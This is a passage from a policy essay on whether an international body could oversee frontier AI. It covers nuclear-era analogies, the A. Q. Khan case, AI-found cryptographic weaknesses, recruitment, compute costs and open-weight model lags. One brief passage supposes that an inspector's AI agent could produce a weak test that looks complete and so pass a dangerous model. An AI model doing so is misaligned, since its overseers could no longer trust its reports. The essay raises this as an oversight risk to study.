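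Soviet espionage provides a rough check on the consultants' estimate. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, who came to Los Alamos with the British team, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. Historians usually estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two. The consultants' figure therefore seems about right for a country that had excellent physicists but still needed years to obtain the uranium and build the reactors. Leaked designs can help a less experienced country much more.

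### How Khan took the centrifuge designs

A gas centrifuge separates uranium by spinning it as a gas, so that the heavier form collects near the wall. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* describes an early study for the US government, which warned that even a relatively underdeveloped country could secretly build a centrifuge plant, and sooner with foreign help. In the 1960s the United States persuaded the Netherlands and other countries to classify the technology. In the 1970s Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands developed it together through the company Urenco.

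Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had studied in Europe, joined one of Urenco's Dutch subcontractors in May 1972. *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005) reports that he visited the enrichment plant at Almelo within a week, without official clearance, and went back many times with his employers' consent. In late 1974 he spent 16 days there unsupervised, translating the designs of advanced German centrifuges. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied blueprints and the names of nearly 100 suppliers.

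Pakistan enriched uranium for the first time in April 1978, less than two and a half years later. By the mid-1980s it had enough for a bomb. Khan went on to supply centrifuge technology to Iran and Libya, and probably to North Korea.

*Part 1* (2021), a summary of a British government file on the affair, blames Dutch security for much of this. Khan's clearance did not cover secret documents, but his managers gave him some by mistake. He took papers home, where his wife helped translate them. A joint commission of the three countries was supposed to approve any outsider working on the project, but nobody told it about Khan, and a security officer later had to retire over this. The rules also treated anyone with a security clearance as safe to see centrifuge designs, although the people who vetted staff were not looking for someone who might help another country build a bomb.

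The British file contains no sign that Khan arrived intending to steal anything, and it dates the first concerns about him to 1975, but Laufer reports that Dutch intelligence was watching him much earlier. According to Kernenergie in Nederland's *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport*, the Dutch government's inquiry could not prove that he had deliberately taken secrets, though it thought that Pakistan had probably obtained the designs through him.

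Urenco made fuel for power stations and was not a control body. The Fuchs case showed that a national project could leak as badly, although he too came from an ally's team. But sharing the work among three governments added a weakness, because Britain and West Germany depended on Dutch vetting they could not see. When a British MP asked the Prime Minister why the Dutch had taken four years to report the breach, she replied that she could not discuss the findings of the Dutch inquiry (Hansard, 1980). An international laboratory with staff from dozens of countries would have many more such gaps unless it did its own vetting, and some member countries would probably refuse to let it investigate their citizens.

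### Respectable programmes and worried rivals

International approval might also make dangerous work look harmless. In the 1960s several governments hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals or release natural gas. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promised countries without the bomb a share in the benefits of "peaceful" explosions, and the IAEA held technical meetings on the subject. When India set off a nuclear device in May 1974, it called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

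International approval gave the Indian government an acceptable name for its test, though it did not supply the device, and India might well have tested one anyway. If the authority proposed in 1946 had studied atomic blasting, as Oppenheimer wanted it to be free to do, it might have provided similar cover.

India called its nuclear test peaceful, but this did not reassure Pakistan. Four months after the test, Khan offered his services to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto. Bhutto had started a weapons programme in 1972, so the test probably made Pakistan work faster on a bomb it already wanted.

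In AI, the evidence for this danger is mostly argument. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023) suggests that the partial success of RLHF helps companies present their models as "safe enough" and argue against limits on development. *Representation Engineering* (2023), which introduced a way to monitor and steer what happens inside a model, concedes that people who worry less about AI deception may race harder to build AI. Nobody has measured either effect. But an international body's approval would probably be more persuasive than a company's own safety paper, so the body would have to be careful about what it appeared to endorse.

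The 1946 *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* answered the fear of racing by arguing that dangerous work became much less dangerous when an organization responsible to all nations did it, because this removed the rivalry. The argument applies only to countries that join and trust the organization. An international AI laboratory that left out China, or that China thought the United States controlled, could look to China much like another rival.

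### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

In December 2026 two AI companies had to decide what to do with a dangerous discovery. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Encryption relies on mathematical problems that take far too long to solve without the key, and a weakness offers a quicker way to solve them. The companies said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics, were unaffected.

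The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. Their statement mentions no other government and does not name the vulnerable algorithms. The companies are also withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They have restricted access to the findings and are trying to stop their models from helping anyone else develop similar attacks.

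The researchers found the weaknesses while testing what unreleased models could do, a task many proposals would assign to international inspectors. An inspection-only body could therefore make such a discovery without training any models. Limiting the body to testing would reduce the risk that its work advances or spreads AI capabilities, but it would still need a plan for handling dangerous results.

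Anthropic had been much more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them put nobody at immediate risk, whereas the later findings concerned cryptography that people still depended on.

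The discoveries soon led to a dispute over who should control the research. Constantin (2026), in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, summarizes an Axios report that the companies had been talking privately since the summer with the National Security Agency (NSA), America's code-breaking agency, and a government centre for AI standards. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

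According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request. The agency was also considering whether to require security clearances for such work and to claim a first look at significant findings. Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026) reports that the NSA disputes having asked for a pause.

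The NSA has a conflict of interest because it both protects American codes and breaks other countries' codes. If it alone knew of a weakness in other countries' encryption, it could spy on them until they changed it. Clark and Roussi (2026), in *The US encryption push unnerves Europe’s cybersecurity apparatus*, report that European officials and researchers fear having to rely on American intelligence agencies to tell them whether their systems are secure.

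### Whom would an international body tell?

An international body would face a harder choice than the two companies did, because it would answer to many governments. If it told only its laboratory's host country about a software weakness, that country could use it to spy on the other members. If it told every member, each one with a capable intelligence service could use the weakness against the rest, and the details would probably soon reach outsiders. The body could instead tell only the people who maintain the affected software, but governments would then ask why an organization they paid for was hiding a threat to their banks and armies.

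The best option is probably to publish the warning and keep the method secret. The body would tell everyone on the same day which systems to replace and how quickly, while a small group of cryptographers from several countries checked the evidence in private. The American announcements partly followed this approach and showed its drawbacks. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026) complains that officials did not name the vulnerable algorithms, which left people to guess from scraps of information. Soghoian fears that panic will lead to rushed upgrades, which cost more and can disable important systems.

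Naming the systems would reduce the guesswork but also show attackers where to look. Governments would still have to spend large sums based on evidence they could not see. They might trust an international body more than the NSA, though, since it would have no spies of its own who could benefit from delay. This is one of the better arguments for giving such work to one.

The founding treaty would need to contain the disclosure rule, because once staff had made a discovery, each government would probably favor the rule that gave it an advantage over the others.

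### Narrower research and fewer laboratories

One reply to critics of a control body's research is that the body could limit itself to verification. Bucknall and colleagues compared four kinds of safety work on which rival countries might cooperate:

| Kind of work | Main dangers | Their judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to verify claims, such as how much compute a training run used | Exposing details of chips and data centres; hidden flaws that let a rival cheat | Less difficult |
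| Shared protocols and good practice | Countries shaping the rules to suit themselves | Less difficult |
| Shared computing and software | Using it to build more capable or harmful systems | More difficult |
| Testing models' abilities | Sharing weapons knowledge and ways to improve models | More difficult |

Measuring how much computing a company has used is unlikely to teach anyone how to build a better model. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent by working together on ways to verify limits on nuclear tests. In the early 1960s, the United States also gave the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

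Verification research also has dangers. A country that helped to design a monitoring device could build in a secret way to fool it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such devices in the open and paying people who find flaws, which makes sense for equipment that every side has to trust.

Inspectors with a verification-only mandate, however, could confirm how much computing a company had used without knowing whether the resulting model was dangerous. To find that out, they would have to test the model themselves or rely on someone else's tests.

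Dangerous work could also take place at a few separate, secure sites, as smallpox research does under the World Health Organization. In 1978, after natural transmission had stopped, a photographer who worked above a research laboratory in Birmingham, England, caught smallpox and died. Governments then gathered the known stocks of the virus into two approved laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. An international committee reviews research proposals, and inspectors check the laboratories' safety. The arrangement has worked fairly well, but in 2014 staff at an American government site found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room.

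Ho and colleagues suggest similar precautions for AI. A joint project could have a clear purpose, admit only countries that accepted certain rules, and leave out those likely to use the technology for war. Managers could split up sensitive information, limit researchers' access to models and review results before publication. These precautions would have made Khan's job much harder if people had followed them. Urenco also had rules about who could see its designs, but busy managers didn't follow them because they needed a translator.

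### Is it safer not to know?

The consultants' main reply was that ignorance is also dangerous. They wrote in the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that people knew very little about what atomic weapons might become, and that a ban on further study would be hard to enforce. If only those who ignored the ban learned more, everyone else would be unprepared.

Anthropic and OpenAI similarly argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that large companies and independent experts also told the government that restrictions would harm national security. The companies have a commercial interest in avoiding restrictions, but the argument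 is strong in this case. Two teams found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others would soon have found some, and replacement standards were already available.

The argument is weaker for the ferret experiments. Perhaps nobody else would have made an airborne form of H5N1 for many years, and no vaccine could have reached most people quickly. Before starting a dangerous project, a control body could reasonably ask whether others are likely to make the discovery soon and whether defenders could use it in time. If both answers are yes, the research probably makes people safer, but if both are no, the body would be creating a danger that might not otherwise have existed.

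### Openness and model weights

Oppenheimer wanted the atomic authority to share everything it learned. He and the other consultants expected that once their plan was in full operation, there would "no longer be secrets about atomic energy", and they considered this the best foundation for security. Someone who read the authority's research on bombs would still have needed uranium or plutonium to build one, which the authority would have owned.

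A laboratory that held frontier models could not be this open with their weights, because running a stolen model takes far less computing power than training one. It would have to guard the weights closely even if its scientists shared Oppenheimer's views. An inspectorate that received copies from companies would have to do the same, and a theft from its computers could expose several companies' best models at once.

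The body could still publish its verification methods and most of its safety research while keeping model weights and attack details secret. But outside scientists could not repeat an experiment on a model they were not allowed to use. If the body declared a model safe, governments and rival companies would have to trust its staff. Supervised access would let outsiders repeat some tests, though each additional person with access might leak secrets.

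Some secrets would become less important with time. Ho and colleagues observed in 2023 that the previous year's frontier models were already outdated and widely available. A body might therefore open its older models and test results to outside scientists after a fixed delay, so that they could at least check its past judgements. It could not apply the same delay to every discovery, because some weaknesses take years to fix. Until recently, Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to take several years to replace their vulnerable cryptography, and organizations with less money and expertise may take longer.

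## Whether an international body could recruit frontier AI researchers

A control body needs staff who understand the work, or even careful rules about secrets and disclosure will be of little use. The consultants of 1946 thought a constructive mission would attract such people. Sceptics think high pay and the chance to work on the best models will keep AI researchers in the companies. If the consultants were right, a public institute with interesting work should be able to fill its posts at a fraction of company pay and keep the people it hires. Sceptics would expect it to have unfilled posts, lose staff quickly and hire few people the companies wanted.

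No international body has tried to hire frontier AI researchers in large numbers. The closest evidence comes from the national institutes that governments have set up since 2023, and from CERN.

### What the companies pay

Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on its employees in the third quarter of 2026, including stock and benefits, according to Kabir (2026) in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*. That averages $106,920 a month per employee, or nearly $1.3 million a year. At OpenAI, stock alone averaged $1.5 million per employee, according to Fore (2026) in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* adds that this was about 34 times what large technology companies typically paid before they went public.

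These averages cover lawyers and sales staff as well as researchers, and leading researchers can earn far more. Much of the pay is stock, which may lose value. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reports that Anthropic's stock compensation rose by $1.9 billion in the first half of the year, while its cash compensation rose by $510 million.

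The United Nations pays its professional staff on a common scale, which the IAEA also uses. On that scale, a senior specialist in Geneva takes home very roughly $150,000 to $200,000 a year, including a cost-of-living supplement, and most countries do not tax this income. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) pays staff below its senior leaders at most £145,000 (about $195,000), or around $120,000 after tax. An international body using the ordinary UN scale could therefore match or beat the take-home pay at the best-known national institute.

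| Employer | Pay | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations, Geneva | Roughly $150,000–200,000 a year | Take-home pay of a senior specialist |
| UK AI Security Institute | Up to about $195,000 a year | Salary before tax, below the senior leaders |
| Anthropic | About $1.3 million a year | Average cost per employee, including stock |
| OpenAI | About $1.5 million a year | Average stock award only |

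An international body could not afford to match the companies' pay for a large staff. Paying a hundred people Anthropic's average would cost about $128 million a year, roughly a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget. Governments would also have to explain why an international civil servant earned several times as much as a head of state.

The gap has also grown. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* puts top pay at about $500,000 in 2017 and says that packages for leading software engineers passed $700,000 around 2023, when the first national institutes opened. OpenAI has since paid retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million. But high pay does not always keep researchers. Kabir mentions one who left Meta after a year, despite reportedly being recruited with a package worth more than $1 billion.

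### Who went to work for the British government

AISI is the best evidence for the consultants' view. The British government founded it in November 2023 to study the most serious risks from advanced AI, and it tests models from all the leading companies. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times, says it has roughly 100 employees, many of whom gave up multimillion-dollar packages to join. AISI itself reports more than 100 technical staff, in addition to its policy and operations staff.

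The companies clearly valued some of AISI's recruits. Geoffrey Irving had led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before he became its chief scientist. In *Why I joined AISI*, he argued that coordination was important and short of resources, and encouraged other technical people to follow him. Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's governance team, became chief technology officer. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, joined from Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco.

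AISI's researchers seem to be good at the work. The Star reports that AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and that Davies's team broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Members of Parliament praised AISI's "impressive and growing" team in May 2024, according to Research Professional News.

AISI recruited these people without building frontier models, so a control body may not need to build them to attract talent. AISI's *Careers* offers candidates early access to several companies' models, ample compute and freedom from "product pressure". The early access gives AISI an advantage over even the richest company, whose employees rarely get to study competitors' unreleased models.

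The consultants could point out that AISI is not a police force either. It has no regulatory power, and it gives its findings to companies that mostly want to fix the problems. Its success is therefore weak evidence that able people would join an inspectorate and spend their days auditing chip records and looking for violations, which is the kind of work the consultants claimed such people avoid.

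Keeping people has been harder. Some of AISI's staff call their time there a "tour of duty", which suggests they never meant to stay for a whole career. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) reports that Nitarshan Rajkumar, one of the founding members, left within a year of the institute's launch. According to AISI, Irving no longer holds his post and Yarin Gal is no longer research director.

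The institute has also changed directors. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reports that Adam Beaumont, from the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced Oliver Ilott. In August 2026 the government appointed Henry de Zoete, a technology adviser who had helped set up the institute, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). Leung stayed and became vice-chair that September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

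AISI's *Current openings at AI Security Institute* listed eight jobs in October 2026, and at least four, including one for research director, only invited expressions of interest. Eight is not many for an organization of AISI's size, so it does not appear to have many unfilled posts. But the list leaves out strong candidates who turned the institute down or never applied.

Staff size is the larger difficulty for an international body meant to lead the field. Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 in September 2026, an increase of more than forty times AISI's entire staff. A public body can test other developers' models with a hundred people who care more about the mission than the money, but it is much less likely to find several thousand such people.

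### Washington and Brussels

The American institute has had more trouble, though not obviously because of low pay. It opened as the US AI Safety Institute and hired Paul Christiano, known for his early work on RLHF, as head of AI safety in 2024. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in early 2025 and soon joined Anthropic. The Trump administration then reorganized the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

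In April 2026 the administration dropped a plan to put a former Anthropic researcher in charge of the centre and chose Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official. A spokesman told The Daily Signal that Fall offered the "scientific leadership" the job needed (*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). Fall resigned three months later, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). MeriTalk reported that the head of its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), would run the centre temporarily.

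The centre, since renamed CAISSI, describes itself as "a startup within government", but none of its six teams was hiring at the end of September 2026, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*. It may have filled its posts or lack the money for more. The Star puts its 2026 funding at about $10 million, enough to pay for about eight people at Anthropic's average cost per person. The British government has given AISI £360 million.

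The European Union's AI Office differs from both because it enforces a law, the AI Act. The European Commission planned for about 140 staff when it launched the office in 2024, and the office had more than 125 by 2025. Many work on policy, law or industrial support instead of testing models. The office hires many of its technical specialists as contract staff, on pay grades that start at roughly €50,000 a year before allowances. It advertised for a lead scientific adviser in late 2024 and was still looking in mid-2025, although that post paid much more.

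The three institutes' records suggest that a government can recruit good researchers if it pays above its usual rates, gives them interesting work and leaves them alone. Britain created a "technical talent allowance" to raise civil service salaries. An international body would need many governments to agree to something similar, and a change of attitude in one large member's government could disrupt the body's leadership, as happened when the US government changed its attitude to its own centre.

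### Why physicists go to CERN

CERN, which European governments founded in 1954, is an international body that leads its field. Its Large Hadron Collider smashes protons together at higher energies than any other machine, and physicists there discovered the Higgs boson in 2012. CERN employs fewer than 3,000 people, mostly engineers, technicians and administrators. More than 10,000 visiting scientists use its equipment, and universities and research institutes around the world pay most of their salaries.

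These visitors come because CERN has the only machine of its kind. The United States began building a larger collider in Texas, but Congress cancelled it in 1993 after the government had spent about $2 billion. After the main American collider near Chicago closed in 2011, anyone who wanted to study collisions at the highest energies had to work with CERN.

CERN had an attractive mission and international support from the start, but American laboratories made many of the main discoveries in its first decades. CERN took a clear lead only after it had the best machine and its rivals had dropped out. This counts against the idea that a noble purpose is enough to attract the best researchers. CERN also had the advantage that no companies were competing for particle physicists with very high salaries.

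An AI body could attract researchers as CERN does only if governments gave it something that researchers could not find elsewhere. Under MAGIC, the proposal for a single lawful developer, that would be the frontier models themselves. A joint safety laboratory would compete with companies that had better models and paid more. An inspectorate with a right to examine every company's unreleased models would have a similar but weaker appeal, and AISI's experience suggests that such access does attract researchers.

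An AI body could also follow CERN's example by inviting university researchers to use its models and compute while their universities kept paying them. This would bring in more people than it could afford to hire, although it could not share companies' secrets with visitors as freely as CERN shares its data.

### Passports, clearances and contracts

An international body has to satisfy its members as well as find good people. The *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed giving "much weight to geographical and national distribution" in choosing the atomic authority's staff, and said the authority's success would depend on the quality of its staff. The UN's charter puts competence first, but its Secretariat also works out how many posts each country should have.

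Frontier AI experience is concentrated in a few companies, most of them in the United States and China. If the body limited Americans to a modest share of its technical posts, it would turn away many of the people who know how frontier models are made. National quotas could help in other ways. A good researcher in Nairobi or São Paulo may find a UN salary very attractive and have little chance of an American visa. The body would also need Chinese staff if it wanted China to trust its findings, but American companies would probably be reluctant to show those staff anything.

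AISI has avoided some of this because it can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, whereas CAISI takes only American citizens. Some AISI posts require security vetting, which usually means at least two years of recent residence in Britain, or ten for the highest level. An international body would have no territory or security service of its own, so it would have to ask each member to vet its own citizens. Other members might not trust the results, given that the Dutch failed to stop Khan. The body might end up like the IAEA, letting only a few people from trusted countries see the most sensitive material.

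Fixed-term contracts would probably harm an AI body less than the seven-year limit has harmed the OPCW. Someone who has dismantled nerve-gas shells is still useful a decade later, but a researcher who left a frontier laboratory seven years ago has missed most of what matters now. An AI body would benefit from a steady supply of people who had recently trained large models, but it would also need a smaller permanent staff to run the inspections and remember what companies had told it in earlier years.

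### Moving between the inspectors and the inspected

The body would have to keep recruiting researchers from the companies it oversaw, and many of these researchers would later return to them. A tester who hopes to work for OpenAI next year has a reason to be lenient with it, even without any improper offer. A tester who still owns OpenAI stock has a more direct reason.

Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair and an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake in the company after joining the institute. Investors valued Anthropic at about $4 billion in early 2023, and in May 2026 The Star reported that it might soon be worth $900 billion. Hogarth called selling "expensive" but right. Few people would give up that much, and a strict rule against owning stock would deter the people who had joined the leading companies early and knew most about them.

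Stopping people from returning to industry would be costly too. At OpenAI's average stock compensation, a researcher would lose about $3 million over a two-year ban. The body could pay people during the ban, as some banks do when staff leave, but it could not pay them that much. It could instead avoid assigning testers to their former employers, but with so few frontier companies, it might then have nobody left who understood a particular company's methods.

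Britain has already had a row about such a move. Matt Clifford, who had advised the Prime Minister on AI, resigned as chair of a public research agency in September 2026 after an MP questioned his new job at Anthropic, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). The chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had written to the government with concerns about what she called a "global lobbying role". Clifford was not an inspector, and there is no sign that he had favoured the company while in office. But an international body would face the same problem under scrutiny from more governments, and a country whose laboratory had failed an inspection would look closely at where the inspector used to work.

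### Could AI agents fill the gap?

Agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, already do much of the programming at the leading AI companies. A control body with fifty good researchers might use them to write tests, search through training records and repeat experiments that once needed a much larger team. Visa rules and national quotas would not limit their use, but the best agents belong to the companies the body would oversee.

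The body would also rely on work it could not fully check. An inspector might ask an agent to write a test for a dangerous ability, get a weak test that looked complete, and use it to pass a model that should have failed, even if nobody at the company intended this.

A company that wanted to hamper its inspectors could also raise its prices or offer them only an older model. It might learn from their requests what they planned to look for. The body could keep its work private by running openly available models on its own computers, but these models are weaker than the best ones.

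A control body could do some checks on its agents by giving them tasks to which it already knew the answers, as the OPCW does when it tests outside laboratories with samples whose contents it knows. It could also give the same job to models from several companies and compare the results. These checks take time, and they require people who understand the research well enough to choose the right test tasks and to see when an agent's answer is wrong. Agents might let the body hire far fewer researchers, but it would still need a few very good ones and would depend on them more.

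### Evidence that would settle it

Public information about the institutes mostly covers headcount and well-known hires. A record of every technical job offer that AISI and similar bodies have made since 2023 would be better evidence, if it showed who refused, which employer they chose, and whether the reason they gave was pay, access to models or something else. If most refusals came from people who had trained frontier models, the sceptics would be right about the group that matters most, even if the institutes had hired many good testers. Data on how long people stay and where they go next would show whether the tour of duty is workable or a slow loss of staff.

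Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 may show how much pay matters in recruiting frontier researchers. Once its researchers can sell their shares, many will no longer need a high salary. If pay has been the main obstacle, public institutes should receive more applications from them over the next year or two. If they don't leave, they are probably staying for access to the best models, and raising UN salaries would do little to change that.

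It is harder to learn whether frontier AI researchers would work for an international body that has nationality quotas and answers to many governments. Governments could find out fairly cheaply by funding fifty posts for three years at AISI's pay rates, open to all nationalities, and giving the staff access to several companies' unreleased models. They could then have this group and a company's own testers examine the same models, and compare their findings.

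## Whether an international body could obtain frontier compute and models

Researchers who join a control body to work on the best models will not stay long if it has none. The body could train frontier models itself, download open-weight models, or get a legal right to examine companies' closed models. Training costs by far the most, and the resulting models might still be worse than those the body could have downloaded.

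### The price of a training run

Companies rarely publish what a model cost to train, but outsiders can estimate it from the number of operations used. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations. It gives a speculative estimate of 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. The largest models of 2026 may have taken about 10^27, roughly in line with the long-term trend.

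An H100 chip running at 40 per cent of its top speed does about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a training run of 10^27 operations takes roughly 700 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $1.4 billion. This is consistent with Belfield's 2024 forecast that frontier runs would soon cost billions of dollars and later tens of billions.

The final training run is only part of the expense, because developers try out many ideas first. Outside analysts estimate that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, mostly on research, and that the final training of the models it released took a small share. The companies that build data centres spend far more. Early in 2026, Amazon told investors to expect about $200 billion of capital spending that year, Google's parent Alphabet $175–185 billion and Meta $115–135 billion. Those sums also cover warehouses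 and servers for other customers, so they overstate what goes into frontier models.

Public computers are much smaller. Isambard-AI in Bristol, which AISI can use, cost £225 million and has 5,448 chips, each about as fast as an H100. JUPITER in Germany, Europe's fastest supercomputer, cost around €500 million and has about 24,000 such chips.

| Computer | Chips | Operations in 100 days | Time to complete a run of 10^27 |
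|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 1.9 × 10^25 | About 15 years |
| JUPITER | About 24,000 | 8 × 10^25 | Over 3 years |
| What a company would need for a 100-day run | About 290,000 | 10^27 | 100 days |

Using all of Isambard-AI for 100 days would provide almost enough compute to train GPT-4, but climate scientists, medical researchers and many others share both machines.

### Turning a shortage of compute into years

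Suppose the leading company can put R times as much compute into a model as the control body can, and the company's compute grows by a factor of g each year. The body then has as much compute today as the company had L years ago, where g multiplied by itself L times equals R. Solving for L gives:

L = ln(R) / ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If R is 10 and g is 4, the body is about 1.7 years behind (2.30 / 1.39).

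The company may also know better methods than the body. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) describes a model's overall capability as the product of training compute and "compute multipliers", the gains from better algorithms and designs. If secret methods make the company's compute three times as productive, its effective advantage is 30-fold, and the lag becomes ln(30) / ln(4), or about 2.5 years.

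This calculation assumes that only compute and methods matter, that the company's advantage stays the same size, and that the body buys new chips as fast as the company does. It also treats methods inconsistently. It counts the company's secret methods today but assumes that the company's methods were just as good in earlier years. If methods improve by a factor of a each year and the secret ones are worth a factor of s, the formula should be:

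L = ln(R × s) / ln(g × a)

If the compute needed falls by two-thirds each year, as Scher and colleagues report, *a* is 3 and the lag in the example falls from 2.5 years to 1.4.

If Britain and Germany gave the body the whole of Isambard-AI and JUPITER, R would be about 10 in late 2026, since the two machines together have about a tenth of the chips that a 100-day run would need. A g of 4 may be too high, because training runs can't outgrow the supply of chips for long, and the computing capacity the world adds each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

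| Assumptions | Lag if g = 4 | Lag if g = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| R = 10, no secret methods | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |
| R = 10, secret methods worth 3, methods otherwise standing still | 2.5 years | 3.7 years |
| R = 10, secret methods worth 3, methods improving threefold a year | 1.4 years | 1.7 years |
| The same, with Isambard-AI alone (R = 53) | 2.0 years | 2.5 years |

Slower growth makes the lag longer, because the company must have taken more years to build up its advantage.

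### Why the best followers are only months behind

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, can be used to check the formula because many come from companies with much less compute than the leaders. For each open model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on an index of general ability. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

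Other measurements give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI found an average of four months in the first part of 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared the leading open model of October 2026 with closed ones on hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had put the hacking gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

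All of these are well below the formula's results. In Epoch AI's data, for example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored slightly higher than Grok 4 had six and a half months earlier, although Grok 4 had used an estimated 86 times as much compute. For that ratio, the simple formula with g at 4 gives a lag of 3.2 years, and still gives 1.8 years after allowing for better methods.

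Grok 4 may have been an inefficient model. Judging by Epoch AI's figures, GPT-5 scored higher with about an eighth of the compute. Followers also have advantages, because they can read published research, skip experiments that failed elsewhere, and train on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of distilling its models through thousands of fake accounts. The leading companies forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers, so an international body could lawfully distill those models only with the companies' permission or under a treaty that overrode the ban.

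A follower doesn't always need a new base model either. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot built the model of that name on the same base as its predecessor and mainly added more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by having it practise tasks and rewarding its successes.

Open models seem to be catching up partly because of how they are tested. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found them four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot practise on. Results can also vary between indexes. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that the model ranked second to Claude Opus 5.5 on another general index in October, which would put it close to the frontier. The private tests are probably the better guide for a control body, which needs to know what a model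 can do on unfamiliar problems.

A company has to divide its chips between research and paying customers. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. A control body would have few users to serve and could spend nearly all its compute on research, but it would miss what companies learn from their customers. The newsletter article *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) suggests that closed companies might pull ahead by training directly on users' feedback.

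### Downloading a model instead of training one

The body could benefit from the followers' work without repeating it. If it had downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro in early December 2026, it would have had a model about three months behind the public frontier, or perhaps eight to ten months behind on harder private tests. To train an equally good model itself, it would have had to match Moonshot's engineers and their speed, when it could have downloaded one for free.

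Researchers can also study a downloaded model's weights and internal workings directly, and remove its safeguards to see what it does without them. Much of the safety research that Ho and colleagues proposed could probably start with open-weight models.

However, developers choose what they publish. Maier reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks on software before releasing it. This is sensible for a public release, but it could mislead a body that used the model to judge how dangerous current methods are. The reduction may not have mattered much here. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the model did about as well as a closed model Anthropic released in June on three new simulated hacking exercises. A company could also stop publishing weights, and a treaty that restricted the spread of dangerous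 models might require it to.

### Models that companies have not released

Raschka's figures compare only public models, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it the following March. Epoch AI dates the publication of OpenAI's o3 to December 2024 and its release to April 2025, almost four months later. If today's leaders hold their best models back for about as long, a body that relied on Kimi K3.1 Pro would be about seven months behind the companies' best private models.

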